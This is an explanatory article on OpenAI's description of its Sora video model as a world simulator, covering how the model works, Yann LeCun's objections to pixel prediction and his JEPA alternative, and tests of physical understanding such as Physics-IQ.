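# OpenAI's claim that Sora is a world simulator, and the debate over generative world models

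## What OpenAI claimed for Sora, and how the model works

Sora was OpenAI's text-to-video system, which generated clips from users' written descriptions. OpenAI announced it on 15 February 2024 with clips of up to a minute, opened it to paying ChatGPT subscribers that December, released a successor called Sora 2 in September 2025, and closed the product in April 2026. On the day of the announcement, thirteen OpenAI researchers, including Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, published a technical report that started an argument which has continued since the product closed.

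Brooks, Peebles and their colleagues described Sora as a step towards a *world simulator*, OpenAI's term for a model that can generate how physical or digital scenes unfold over time. AI researchers already used a related term, *world model*, for a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, and they immediately disagreed about whether Sora was one. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, became the best-known sceptic. He argued that generating pixels is the wrong way to learn how the world works.

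### The four claims

OpenAI's report *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) contains three claims that are easy to confuse. The launch page, *Creating video from text*, adds a fourth.

- Sora already simulates "some aspects of people, animals and environments from the physical world".
- These abilities are "purely phenomena of scale". They appeared because OpenAI trained a large model with a lot of computation, and nobody built in rules about three-dimensional space or about objects.
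- Scaling up video models further is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world".
- The ability to understand and simulate the real world will be "an important milestone for achieving AGI".

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines it in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

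A critic can accept OpenAI's claim that Sora reproduces some regularities of the physical world and still doubt its forecast that a larger Sora would reproduce the rest. The claim about scale matters most because the forecast depends on it. Object permanence, for example, is the continued existence of an object, with the same properties, while it is hidden or out of view. If Sora's clips show object permanence only because OpenAI used more computation, then using still more is a natural way to get the missing abilities. If it came from something else, such as a careful choice of training footage, the forecast loses its main support.

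OpenAI was also not quite consistent about how capable Sora was. In the report, its researchers wrote that Sora could simulate "some aspects" of the physical world and that it "often, though not always" kept objects in existence. On the launch page, published the same day, OpenAI wrote that the model understands how the things in a prompt "exist in the physical world", and that it had "solved" the problem of keeping a subject the same when it briefly leaves the view.

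### From video to tokens and back

Sora combines two older techniques. A transformer, the kind of network behind the GPT language models, processes a sequence of small units called tokens and computes how each one relates to the others. A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) combined the two for still images and called the result a diffusion transformer. (Peebles did that work as an intern at Meta's AI laboratory, where LeCun was chief scientist.) Sora extends the design to video.

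OpenAI published no sizes for Sora, so the numbers below are only illustrative and follow open models of the same general type. *Open-Sora* (2024), which is modelled on OpenAI's report, and *Wan* (2025) both shrink video by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in each spatial direction. One second of video with 24 frames of 256 by 256 pixels contains about 1.57 million pixels.

An encoder network first compresses the clip into a much smaller grid of numbers, which is the clip's position in a *latent space*. With the ratios above, 24 frames become 6 and each 256-by-256 picture becomes 32 by 32, so the grid has 6 × 32 × 32 = 6,144 positions. Each position holds a short list of numbers (16 in *Wan*) that summarises a small region of the picture over four frames. *Wan* compresses the opening frame in space only, so its exact number of positions would be slightly different. OpenAI also trained a decoder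 to turn such grids back into pixels. Compressing the clip saves computation, because running diffusion directly on high-resolution pixels takes far more.

Next, Sora cuts the grid into tokens called *spacetime patches*, small blocks that each cover an area of the picture and a short stretch of time. If a patch is 1 latent frame deep and 2 by 2 positions wide, as in *Wan*, the example gives 6 × 16 × 16 = 1,536 tokens, each representing 1,024 of the original pixels. The same scheme works for still images, which are treated as one-frame videos, and for training videos of different shapes. OpenAI trained a model on videos at their native sizes and compared it with a version trained on square crops, which sometimes generated videos with the subject partly out of the frame.

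Training then works as follows. The researchers take a clip's patches, add random noise to them, and have the transformer estimate the clean originals. In the standard formulation that Peebles and Xie use, the mixture is

noisy patch = *a* × clean patch + *b* × noise, with *a*² + *b*² = 1,

where *a* is close to 1 for light noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. The training procedure measures the squared error of the network's estimate, adjusts the network's weights to reduce it, and repeats this over a huge number of clips and noise levels. Some descriptions have the network predict the noise and others the clean patch. The two come to nearly the same thing, because anyone who knows the noisy patch and the noise can solve for the clean one. Nothing in this error mentions gravity, solidity or objects. If the network ends up encoding such things, it is because they help it guess what the noise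 has covered.

The network bases its prediction partly on text. OpenAI trained a separate captioning model to write detailed descriptions of every training video, and used a GPT model to expand users' short prompts into similarly detailed descriptions.

Attention matters more for object permanence than any other part of the design. It lets a transformer use information from other tokens when it updates one token. Peebles, by then head of the Sora team, explained its role in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a podcast interview recorded after the release of Sora 2. In a traditional diffusion transformer for video, every spacetime patch can use information from every other patch in the clip. If a dog walks behind a parked van at the start of a clip and comes out near the end, the patches that show it coming out can use the patches that show it going in, however many frames lie between.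 Older systems that generated video frame by frame tended to drift, and Peebles credits the whole-clip method with fixing that.

The method takes a lot of computation. According to *VIGOR* (2026), a paper on the geometry of generated video, the computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. The one-second example involves about 2.4 million pairs of tokens. A minute of video at the same small size has 60 times as many tokens and 3,600 times as many pairs, or roughly 8.5 billion.

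To generate a clip, Sora starts with a grid of pure noise in the shape the user wants. It removes the noise over many steps, guided by the text prompt, and then the decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

This bears on the claim that Sora's abilities are purely a matter of scale. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Peebles, who invented the diffusion transformer, called the design "a really powerful inductive bias for video". An inductive bias is an assumption built into a network's design before any training. His statement is compatible with OpenAI's report, because OpenAI ruled out only explicit biases about 3D, objects and the like, and attention across a clip contains no rule about either. But "purely" understates the role Peebles gives to the design.

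### What OpenAI showed

Peebles and Xie had already measured the link between computation and quality for still images. They trained twelve models, combining four model sizes with three patch sizes, and found that those using more computation per image consistently scored better on a standard measure, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. For video, OpenAI published a visual comparison without scores. Its report shows clips generated from the same text and starting noise at three levels of training computation: a base level, 4 times as much, and 32 times as much. The clips clearly look better with more computation, but that doesn't necessarily make them more physically correct. The measure used for still images doesn't assess physical correctness either.

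The remaining evidence is a set of clips, which OpenAI grouped under four abilities:

- 3D consistency: as the virtual camera moves and turns, people and scenery shift as they would in a solid space.
- Long-range coherence and object permanence: people, animals and objects can survive being hidden or leaving the frame, and a character can keep the same appearance across several shots.
- Interaction with the world: a painter leaves brush strokes that stay on the canvas, and a man eating a burger leaves bite marks. OpenAI wrote that Sora can "sometimes" do this.
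- Digital worlds: given a caption that mentions the video game Minecraft, Sora generates footage that looks like play, with the game world and the player's movements both coming from the model.

OpenAI says that in the Minecraft clips, Sora controls the player as well as drawing the scene. No person is pressing keys, so the clips don't show whether the generated world would respond correctly if someone did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator*, a news article from the day after the launch, nevertheless told readers that Sora can generate interactive 3D worlds.

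OpenAI called its evaluation of Sora qualitative and stated that the report leaves out "model and implementation details". It also stated on the launch page that Sora generated every video there directly, without modification. That rules out retouching, but OpenAI could still have picked the best of many attempts, and it did not give the number of attempts behind each clip. In the report, OpenAI presented a burger with a bite mark as a success. On the launch page, it used a cookie that shows no mark after a bite as its example of what may go wrong. The same model can produce both results, but OpenAI did not publish how often each happens. Nor did it publish any measurement of whether falling, colliding or breaking objects in Sora's videos move as real ones do.

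The evidence supports some of the four claims much better than others. The first claim is only that Sora can reproduce some aspects of the world some of the time, and a handful of good clips is enough to show that. Testing the claim about scale would require knowing the size of the model, what was in the training data, and what happens when one varies while the other stays fixed. OpenAI declined to comment on its training data, and The Decoder reported that Jim Fan of Nvidia and others suspected it included footage from Unreal Engine 5, a program for rendering 3D games. If they were right, some of Sora's skill with moving cameras may come from geometrically exact footage rendered by a 3D engine. That would not contradict OpenAI's statement about the model's design, but it would make scale a less complete explanation. The evidence for the forecast is three points on a curve with no units.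 OpenAI stated the link to AGI as a belief and gave no argument for it.

### How OpenAI restated the claim

OpenAI repeated this claim when it released Sora as a product in December. Its launch post, *Sora is here* (2024), again describes the model as a foundation for AI that "understands and simulates reality", but later acknowledges that Sora "often generates unrealistic physics".

OpenAI restated the claim most fully when it introduced the second model, in *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Sora team compared the original Sora to GPT-1, the company's first GPT language model, from 2018. They said that with the original Sora, video generation began to work and "simple behaviors like object permanence emerged from scaling up pre-training compute". Sora 2, they suggested, might be the equivalent of GPT-3.5, the models behind the first ChatGPT. They took Sora 2 as "validation" that training larger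 networks on more video will bring the company closer to simulating reality, and said their goal was "general-purpose world simulators and robotic agents".

The comparison with GPT is an argument by analogy. Language models went from curiosities to useful tools over a few years, largely by getting bigger, so a reader who accepts that video models are now where language models were in 2022 will expect them to improve in the same way. Critics dispute whether they will, and the comparison alone can't show that they will. OpenAI again gave little evidence about physics. The summary of the *Sora 2 System Card*, the accompanying safety document, lists "more accurate physics" among the new abilities but gives no measurement.

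OpenAI's account had changed in two ways since 2024, though. First, OpenAI no longer credited scale alone. When the Sequoia Capital interviewers asked whether Sora 2 was purely a product of scaling, Peebles answered that the team had spent a long time on basic research into generative modelling. Peebles added that the more intelligent behaviour of simulated people did come mostly from scale, much as object permanence had appeared in the first Sora above some threshold of computation, which Peebles did not specify. Second, the simulator's role had changed a little. In 2024 OpenAI described Sora as a foundation for models that would understand the world. In the Sora 2 post, OpenAI wrote that systems with better world simulation would be critical for *training* AI models that understand it. This makes the simulator something like a practice environment for other systems, so it has to respond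 to their actions, which text-to-video models were not built to do.

### Two meanings of "world model"

In its 2024 report, OpenAI called Sora a simulator but did not call it a "world model". Others did, and much of the debate since then comes from two different uses of that phrase. Researchers have not settled on one. *World Models*, a long survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), still treats what exactly counts as a world model as an open question.

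In the broad sense, a world model is any learned model that predicts how a situation will develop. Sora is one, and more specifically a *generative* world model, because it produces the observations themselves, here video frames, and not only an abstract description of them. Critics can still call it a poor world model, but that is a dispute about its accuracy, which tests can measure.

In the strict sense, the one LeCun uses, a world model predicts the consequences of an agent's actions. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, write it as a function, *T*: *S* × *A* → Π(*S*), which takes the current state of the world and an action and returns a probability for each possible next state. Researchers call a model that takes actions as input *action-conditioned*. Sora takes text, images or video, and has no separate input for an action. Wang and colleagues left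 pure text-to-video models out of their survey of 200 papers because such models lack this input. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the robotics literature, likewise does not count a model as a world model merely because it generates plausible video. *OpenWorldLib* (2026), which proposes its own definition, excludes text-to-video generation because it does not require a model to perceive and analyse a complex environment before producing its output.

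A prompt to Sora can describe an action ("a hand pushes the cup to the left"), and Sora can also extend an existing video, but a sentence specifies a movement only coarsely. Sora's attention also runs across the whole clip, which helps keep objects from disappearing but means that the early frames are generated together with the late ones. An agent acting in a simulator needs to see the next moment before it chooses what to do after that. It also often needs to read the state of the world, such as where the cup is and how fast it is moving, which a conventional physics engine can report and a video only shows. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 163 papers presenting a working model offered a way to query such quantities while the model runs, although nearly all of the models were action-conditioned or steerable in some other way.

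## The argument over predicting pixels: LeCun's case and the Sora researchers' replies

LeCun's objection to Sora follows from his view that a world model is something an agent uses to decide what to do. In a post on X in February 2024, within days of OpenAI's announcement, he wrote that modelling the world for action by generating pixels is "wasteful and doomed to failure". He compared it to "analysis by synthesis", a largely abandoned idea in which a program interprets an image by trying to regenerate it from its possible causes. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Video-Generating AI Is “Doomed to Failure,” Says Meta’s Top AI Scientist* also quotes a follow-up post in which LeCun had no complaint about the method "if your purpose is to actually generate videos", so better-looking clips would not answer his objection.

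### Four separate premises

His case combines four premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

LeCun doubts that realistic clips are evidence of understanding. The space of plausible videos is very large, he wrote in a post that appears on the blog of the headset maker Vive, and a generator "merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed". Countless videos fit the prompt "a glass falls off a table", for example, and Sora succeeds by producing any of them. Predicting what will happen to one particular glass that is already halfway over the edge is harder, because the prediction has to cover the likely outcomes and leave out the rest. This premise is sound, and it applies to every clip OpenAI published at the launch. Those clips therefore can't establish that Sora understands what it depicts, though it still might.

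He also argues that the future of a video is too uncertain to predict in detail. He explained why in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A language model can't predict exactly which word comes next, but its vocabulary is finite, so it can compute a probability for every token. No network can do the same for every possible video frame. Even for a small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible versions has about 473,000 digits. LeCun's example is a camera panning across a room. A system might predict that a wall and a light will come into view, but it can't predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet.

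LeCun also objects that generating video wastes a network's capacity on details that are unpredictable and irrelevant. When a car drives past trees on a windy day, nobody can predict how the leaves will move, and the driver doesn't need to know, but the network has to draw them anyway. He called pixel-level prediction "a terrible idea" for training a world model for recognition or planning, according to The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*.

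Finally, a world model in LeCun's sense must take actions as input, and Sora doesn't.

### Blur, and why diffusion avoids it

The premise about uncertainty has a simple mathematical core. Suppose a pixel in the next frame will be white (1) or black (0) with equal chance, and a network has to give one guess, *g*. Its expected squared error is

½(1 − *g*)² + ½*g*² = (*g* − ½)² + ¼.

The error is smallest at *g* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a guess of 0 or 1. Training therefore pushes the network towards grey, a value the pixel will never have. If a ball may roll left or right, the best single guess is a picture with two half-transparent balls. LeCun and his colleagues encountered this blur in their own work on video prediction, published in 2016.

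Sora's training also uses squared error, so one might expect it to produce the same grey. It doesn't, because a diffusion model makes many guesses in a row and each one starts from a partly noisy picture. Let *w* be the weight on the clean pixel (the *a* of the noising formula in the previous section) and *y* the noisy value that the network receives. For the black-or-white pixel, Bayes' rule gives the guess with the smallest squared error:

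best guess = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*)), where *k* = (*wy* − *w*²/2) / (1 − *w*²).

For a noisy value of 0.8, the best guess under heavy noise (*w* = 0.1) is 0.52, which is still almost exactly grey. At *w* = 0.9 it is 0.84, and at *w* = 0.99 it is almost 1. When generation starts, the network's guess is close to the average, and the program moves only a small step towards it before the network makes a new one. By then the random noise has tilted the picture slightly towards one outcome, and later steps strengthen the tilt. A well-trained model ends at white in about half of its runs and at black in the rest. The range of possible outcomes appears across many clips, each of which shows one definite outcome.

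LeCun doesn't dispute this. In the slides for a lecture at Brown University, *World Models: Enabling the next AI revolution* (2026), he lists diffusion among the methods that sample one outcome from a set of possible ones. Sora is a diffusion model, so it doesn't have the problem with blur that affects predictors that give a single guess.

"Pixel" is also a slightly loose term for what Sora predicts, because it runs diffusion on a compressed latent grid. In the previous section's example, one second of video has about 4.7 million colour values, while its latent grid has about 98,000 numbers, or 48 times fewer. The compression removes a lot of detail before the diffusion transformer starts work, but a decoder must still be able to rebuild the picture. It therefore drops only what a viewer wouldn't miss, and unpredictable details such as the leaves remain. LeCun's point about computation still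 applies, but less strongly.

LeCun also distrusts reconstruction because of his own experience with it. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and colleagues at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, had spent about ten years training networks to fill in missing or damaged parts of images and video. They hoped the networks would learn features useful for other tasks, such as recognising objects. He called the result "essentially a complete failure". The same architecture did much better at recognition when the researchers trained it on labelled images. This evidence is relevant to Sora, since removing noise is a kind of reconstruction. But the methods he named were plain networks, GANs, VAEs and masked autoencoders, not diffusion transformers, and nobody had trained the older systems to produce anything like Sora's video.

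### Does a text-prompted video model have a state?

LeCun's demand for an action input is part of a definition that he wrote out in 2024 as two equations:

*h*ₜ = Enc(*x*ₜ)

*s*ₜ₊₁ = Pred(*h*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *z*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is what the agent observes at time *t*, for example an image from a car's dashboard camera. Enc is a trained encoder, and *h*ₜ is the representation it computes from *x*ₜ. The model's previous estimate of the state of the world is *s*ₜ. The action being considered is *a*ₜ, say turning the wheel ten degrees to the right. The latent variable *z*ₜ stands for whatever the agent doesn't know and would need for an exact prediction, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. Pred is a trained predictor, and its output *s*ₜ₊₁ is the estimated state at the next moment. An agent with such a model can try out several actions in the model and choose the one with the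 best predicted state. The state may leave out anything that doesn't matter for the choice.

Sora matches only part of this. It has an encoder, and its random starting noise plays roughly the role of *z*ₜ. It has no *a*ₜ, and it is hard to say what its *s*ₜ would be. In *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe large video models as "stateless" because they use the whole history of frames in place of a state. This keeps all the observed information, but the history grows with every frame, as do the memory and computation needed to use it, while a compact state stays the same size. Even without a separate state variable, a network might work out positions and speeds internally from the frames, though this would be harder to check.

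Wang, Chen and colleagues also raise a problem about *dynamics*, the rules by which one state leads to the next. If the prompt mentions a falling apple and the apple in the video falls, the model may have captured how apples behave, or it may only have followed the prompt. Attention across the whole clip adds to the problem, because the model never generates the future from the past alone.

Peebles gave a relevant example in the Sequoia Capital interview, a prompt about a basketball star who wants to make a free throw. If the simulated player misses, he said, Sora 2 will usually show the ball rebounding off the backboard rather than guide it into the hoop to satisfy the prompt. He had not seen that in earlier video models. This is the right kind of evidence, because the prompt favours one outcome and the physics another. But it is anecdotal, since Peebles gave no count of how often it happens.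 Missed free throws are also common enough in real footage that a model could copy them without having learned much about how balls bounce.

### LeCun's alternative: predicting representations

JEPA, short for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, is LeCun's proposal for making predictions without having to generate details such as the leaves. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a version in which *x* might be a segment of video and *y* the segment that follows. Two encoders turn them into representations, *sx* and *sy*. A predictor estimates *sy* from *sx*, and it may use a latent variable to represent what *x* doesn't determine about *y*. Training reduces the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. No decoder turns the prediction back into a picture. In lecture slides, LeCun (2025) also gives the predictor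 an action as input.

A two-pixel clip shows the appeal of predicting representations instead of pixels. One pixel shows a ball on a predictable path, and the other shows a leaf that turns black (0) or white (1) at random with equal probability. If a pixel predictor can make only one guess, its best guess for the leaf is gray, and its average squared error on that pixel can't fall below 0.25, however large the network is. A diffusion model avoids the gray by sampling black or white, but it must still learn how the leaf varies. If a JEPA encoder keeps the ball's pixel and drops the leaf's, the prediction error can fall to zero.

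An encoder that gives the same output for every input also gets an error of zero, though, and is useless. Researchers call this *collapse*. The prediction error alone can't tell a good representation from an empty one, so the training has to include something else that prevents it, and LeCun's field has developed several methods:

- Contrastive methods also show the network pairs of images that differ and push their representations apart.
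- Distillation methods, which Meta used for V-JEPA, train only one of the two encoders directly. The other is a slowly updated copy, and the training error never adjusts it.
- Information-maximising methods penalise representations that carry too little information. One of them, SIGReg, pushes the representations of many inputs towards an even, bell-shaped spread in all directions, which a constant output can't have.

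In his 2026 slides LeCun recommends dropping contrastive methods in favour of regularised ones such as SIGReg.

V-JEPA, the video version of JEPA, came out at almost the same time as Sora. Meta's researchers hide one region of the picture, typically for 16 frames, and train the system to predict the representation of the complete clip. LeCun said that a classifier using these representations could tell what action a video showed "with pretty good accuracy". Meta also claimed that discarding unpredictable information makes V-JEPA 1.5 to 6 times more efficient in training and in its use of examples than filling in every missing pixel. That saving is worthwhile but modest compared with the 32-fold range of computation in OpenAI's own demonstration of scaling, and a company with enough money can do without it. Showing that pixel prediction is "wasteful" therefore does not establish LeCun's claim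 that it is "doomed".

V-JEPA also had no action input in February 2024. LeCun told Fridman that planning would need a slightly modified version, with the action fed to the predictor. Meta built one the following year. The researchers first trained V-JEPA 2 without actions on a dataset with more than a million hours of internet video, then trained an action-conditioned model on less than 62 hours of robot video, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. By LeCun's definition, neither Sora nor the first V-JEPA was a complete world model. The missing action input is a fair criticism of Sora as OpenAI released it, but not of generating pixels, because developers can add an action input to a generative model too.

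JEPA also has a weakness that pixel prediction lacks. Its training determines what the encoder keeps before anyone knows what the task will be, so the encoder may discard details the task needs. LeCun said of the leaves that you can't predict them and you don't care about them, but a JEPA's training error depends only on whether something is predictable, not on whether it matters. Whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb is hard to predict and matters a great deal. A hairline crack in a cup is usually unimportant, but it matters if a robot has to pick the cup up. Training a model to reproduce the footage rewards it for representing both, as long as they are visible.

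LeCun has partial answers to this. The methods for preventing collapse push the encoder to keep as much information as it can, and the latent variable can represent the pedestrian's choice. He also wants several levels of representation. The lower levels would keep detail for short-term prediction, and the higher levels would drop it for long-term prediction. In 2024, however, he said nobody knew how to train a system to learn levels suitable for planning.

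### What the Sora researchers replied

In 2024 the Sora team relied mainly on the analogy with GPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video" with plans to scale* covers a talk at which Brooks and Peebles said they expected larger models to handle complex physics and causality better. The outlet itself contrasts their talk with LeCun's objections, and it reports no reply to him from the speakers. The GPT analogy also doesn't address LeCun's strongest point. He agrees that scaling worked for text, but thinks it worked because text is discrete.

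Peebles went further in the Sequoia Capital interview. The arguments that follow bear directly on LeCun's premises, though Peebles didn't mention LeCun when he made them.

The Sora researchers' most important reply is that prediction forces a model to learn how the world works. Peebles said a language model has to "develop an internal representation of how the world functions" to predict the next token well, and he considers video "really analogous". LeCun partly agrees. He answered "probably yes" when Fridman asked whether one can build a world model by prediction, but he disagrees with the Sora researchers about what the model should predict.

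Peebles's argument is weakest on how much a model must learn about physics to reduce its training error. A 10-by-10-pixel ball covers about 0.15% of a 256-by-256 frame. If it rolls behind a box and never comes out, the resulting error is tiny compared with what the model can gain by rendering walls and foliage slightly better. The model can also reduce its error by learning how balls usually move in footage, without learning a rule that would hold in unusual cases. Peebles has a reasonable answer to the first problem. Words that require reasoning also account for a small part of the total error in text, but language models learned to get many of them right once they were large enough. If the same is true of video, physical errors should shrink with scale. Researchers would still need test cases outside the range of the training data to find out whether the model has learned the rule or only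 the usual cases.

Peebles also pointed to the amount of data available. He said that "the intelligence per bit of video is much lower" than for text, but that there is so much more video that the total is much higher, and that he found it hard to imagine ever running out. LeCun makes a similar comparison. In March 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much as the text used to train a language model. In his 2026 slides, with a lower figure for the optic nerve and a larger one for the text, the two are nearly equal, at 1.1 × 10¹⁴ and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. He adds that the child's 16,000 waking hours correspond to only half an hour of uploads to YouTube. So both men believe that video holds a huge amount of information that text lacks. But Peebles's remark about intelligence per bit comes close to granting LeCun's point about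 waste. If most of the bits carry little intelligence, a model that has to reproduce nearly all of them spends most of its computation on details that matter little. More data doesn't change that, although cheaper computation might.

In his boldest suggestion, Peebles said he "wouldn't be surprised" if video were "AGI complete for building a general purpose world simulator". He seems to have meant that video alone would be enough to build one, though he expected that some physical agency would help. V-JEPA 2 gives him some unexpected support, since Meta's researchers also took nearly all of their training data from passive video. They still needed some robot footage to connect what the model had learned to actions.

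Sora can't show that video alone is enough, because OpenAI trained it on detailed written captions and used a GPT model to rewrite users' prompts. In Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*, Ethan He, who built the video generator Grok Imagine at xAI, argues that video models get their intelligence primarily from language models, not from video data. If he is right, some of what looks like physical understanding in a clip may come from a language model that described the right outcome.

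Ordinary footage also doesn't show the forces inside a beam or the concentration of a chemical in a cell. A model can infer such quantities only where they leave visible traces. Peebles imagined that scientists might one day run biological experiments inside Sora and no longer need a laboratory, but a biologist would need a way to read these quantities out of the model.

### LeCun's position in 2026

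LeCun confirmed in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company. In a post quoted in TechTalks' *What is next for Yann LeCun after his departure from Meta?* (2025), he presented it as a continuation of his research on what he calls Advanced Machine Intelligence. The company, AMI Labs, now has a commercial interest in his side of the argument, as OpenAI had in the other.

If anything, his views have hardened. In the Brown University slides of April 2026, he says that world models should not be world simulators, digital twins, generative models or video generation systems. He says they should instead be action-conditioned predictors that work in an abstract representation space and are preferably differentiable, so that a planner can calculate how a small change in an action would change the outcome. He advises other researchers to abandon generative models. By then his main target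 was AI agents in general. Brown University (2026) quotes him telling the audience that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their actions. In a conversation the same year, which Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*, he said that a system that can do so is the only way to build a reliable agent.

In March 2024 LeCun told Fridman that language models "can't really reason". Two years later he opened the same lecture by asking why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. His theory allows for this, because code and mathematics, unlike a dinner table, consist of discrete symbols. But he had underestimated how far generative training would go even with discrete symbols, where he thought it worked, which is a reason for caution about his forecasts.

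## Tests of physics and object permanence

The argument over pixels doesn't settle whether video models learn physical rules or only the usual cases. Developers and critics first argued about this using individual clips. Researchers later trained small models on simulated physics, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. They also tested finished models on filmed experiments and impossible events.

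### Failures in Sora's clips

OpenAI itself published the first list of failures. In the February 2024 report, its researchers wrote that Sora does not accurately model many basic interactions, such as glass shattering, and that eating food does not always change the food. The launch page showed more faults. In one clip of wolf pups playing on a gravel road, new pups spontaneously appear. In another, archaeologists dig a plastic chair out of the sand, and the chair bends and drifts as if it were not rigid.

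Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued in his newsletter that month that most such glitches never occur in real footage, so Sora can't have copied them from its training data. He concluded that the fault lies in how the model reconstructs a scene, and that more data won't fix it.

OpenAI's best reply came with Sora 2. OpenAI wrote that the model's mistakes "frequently appear to be mistakes of the internal agent" that it implicitly models. On this view, when a missed shot rebounds off the backboard in the basketball example from the previous section, the simulated player has made a mistake but the ball obeys physics. The distinction is fair, since a good simulator should be able to show a miss. But it only excuses errors that a person in the scene could make, and nobody in the scene can make a chair go soft or a wolf pup appear. OpenAI also didn't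 say how many of Sora 2's errors are of each kind.

Selected clips can't settle the debate for either side. If a model gets a prompt right in only 5% of attempts, someone who tries 50 times still has a 92% chance of getting at least one good clip. A critic has the same chance of finding a bad clip in 50 attempts with a model that is right 95% of the time. Researchers still argue from examples. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) supports its description of video models as potential world simulators with a clip of a basketball bouncing down stairs, generated by Google DeepMind's Veo 3.

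### Small models in a simulated world

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by controlling the training data. They built small diffusion transformers with the same general design as Sora and trained them from scratch on videos from a two-dimensional physics simulator.

The main experiment covered three kinds of motion: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling after a horizontal launch. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. A program then located the balls by colour, calculated their velocities and compared them with the simulator's. The researchers varied the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos and the model from 22 million to 310 million parameters.

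Within the range of sizes and speeds used in training, scaling worked very well. For the ball moving at constant speed, the average velocity error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the largest with the most. Even the simulator's own videos have a measured error of 0.010, because the measuring program isn't perfect.

For out-of-distribution cases, with sizes or speeds outside that range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data made no consistent difference. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A still larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

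The rule in this case is simple, since the ball keeps its speed. Further tests suggested that the models were imitating similar training examples instead of applying this rule. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on slow and fast balls, then gave it opening frames of a ball at a medium speed. The generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards the speeds in the training set. They trained another model on fast balls moving in both directions. When given a slow ball moving to the right, this model sometimes made the ball reverse direction.

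The researchers also tested which features the models match first. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square as soon as the given frames ended, and a red square turned into a ball. They found no exception in 1,400 test cases. Similar comparisons showed that the models match colour first, then size, then velocity, then shape. This may help explain why larger video generators have trouble preserving shapes, which is part of object permanence.

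These results weaken Marcus's inference. No training video showed a ball turning into a square, yet the model generated such a video because it followed its training data too closely. A glitch that never occurs in the training data can still come from a gap in that data, and in that case more varied data might remove it.

Kang and colleagues found evidence for this in a more complicated simulation, where balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. They held back ten combinations for testing and asked people to mark videos that looked physically wrong.

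| Combinations in training | Wrong videos, familiar combinations | Wrong videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so adding combinations also added data. But the model trained on six combinations was already almost always right on those six, so it seems to have lacked variety more than data. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations got 24% of the new ones wrong.

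Whether scale suffices, as OpenAI claims, therefore depends largely on what a developer scales. Larger models and more footage of familiar situations reduce errors in those situations. More varied footage also helps with new combinations, and the models could fill small gaps between the speeds they had trained on. With enough variety, most everyday scenes might be close to something in the training set, and a video model could handle them without learning physical laws. Such a model might be good enough for films, but it would be much less useful to an engineer who wants to know what happens under conditions nobody has filmed.

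The experiment can't show that a model of Sora's size would fail in the same way. The largest network was small by current standards, and each network in the main experiment was trained on a single kind of motion. If every ball in the training data moves within a narrow range of speeds, training does little to favour a general rule over a good approximation for that range. Real footage contains a far wider range of speeds and objects, so a general rule might be the easiest way to reduce the error. But *Towards World Simulator* (2025), which tested finished video generators on prompts about physical laws, also concluded that larger models and better prompts were not enough.

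### Predicting filmed experiments

To test finished models against real events, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 small experiments for a benchmark called Physics-IQ. In one, a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle falls over. Others involve liquids, mirrors, magnets and heat. They filmed from three angles and ran each experiment twice, because real dominoes don't fall in quite the same way each time.

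Each video lasts eight seconds. A model receives the first three seconds, or only their last frame if it accepts a single image, and generates the remaining five. Most models, including Sora, also receive a written description that doesn't reveal the outcome.

Three of the four measures compare where movement occurs in the real and generated videos. The simplest divides the number of pixels that move in both by the number that move in either. The other two also take account of when the movement happens and how much of it there is. The fourth is the squared difference in pixel values. The score divides each of the three overlaps by the overlap between the two real takes, averages the results, and subtracts the amount by which the pixel error exceeds that of the real takes. For Sora this gives

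⅓ (0.138/0.678 + 0.047/0.535 + 0.063/0.577) − (0.030 − 0.002) ≈ 0.1,

or about 10 on a scale where a second real take scores 100. Sora's published score was 10.0, the lowest of the eight systems tested. The best, a version of Google's VideoPoet that received several frames, scored 29.5. Among models that received a single image, Runway Gen 3 did best with 22.8.

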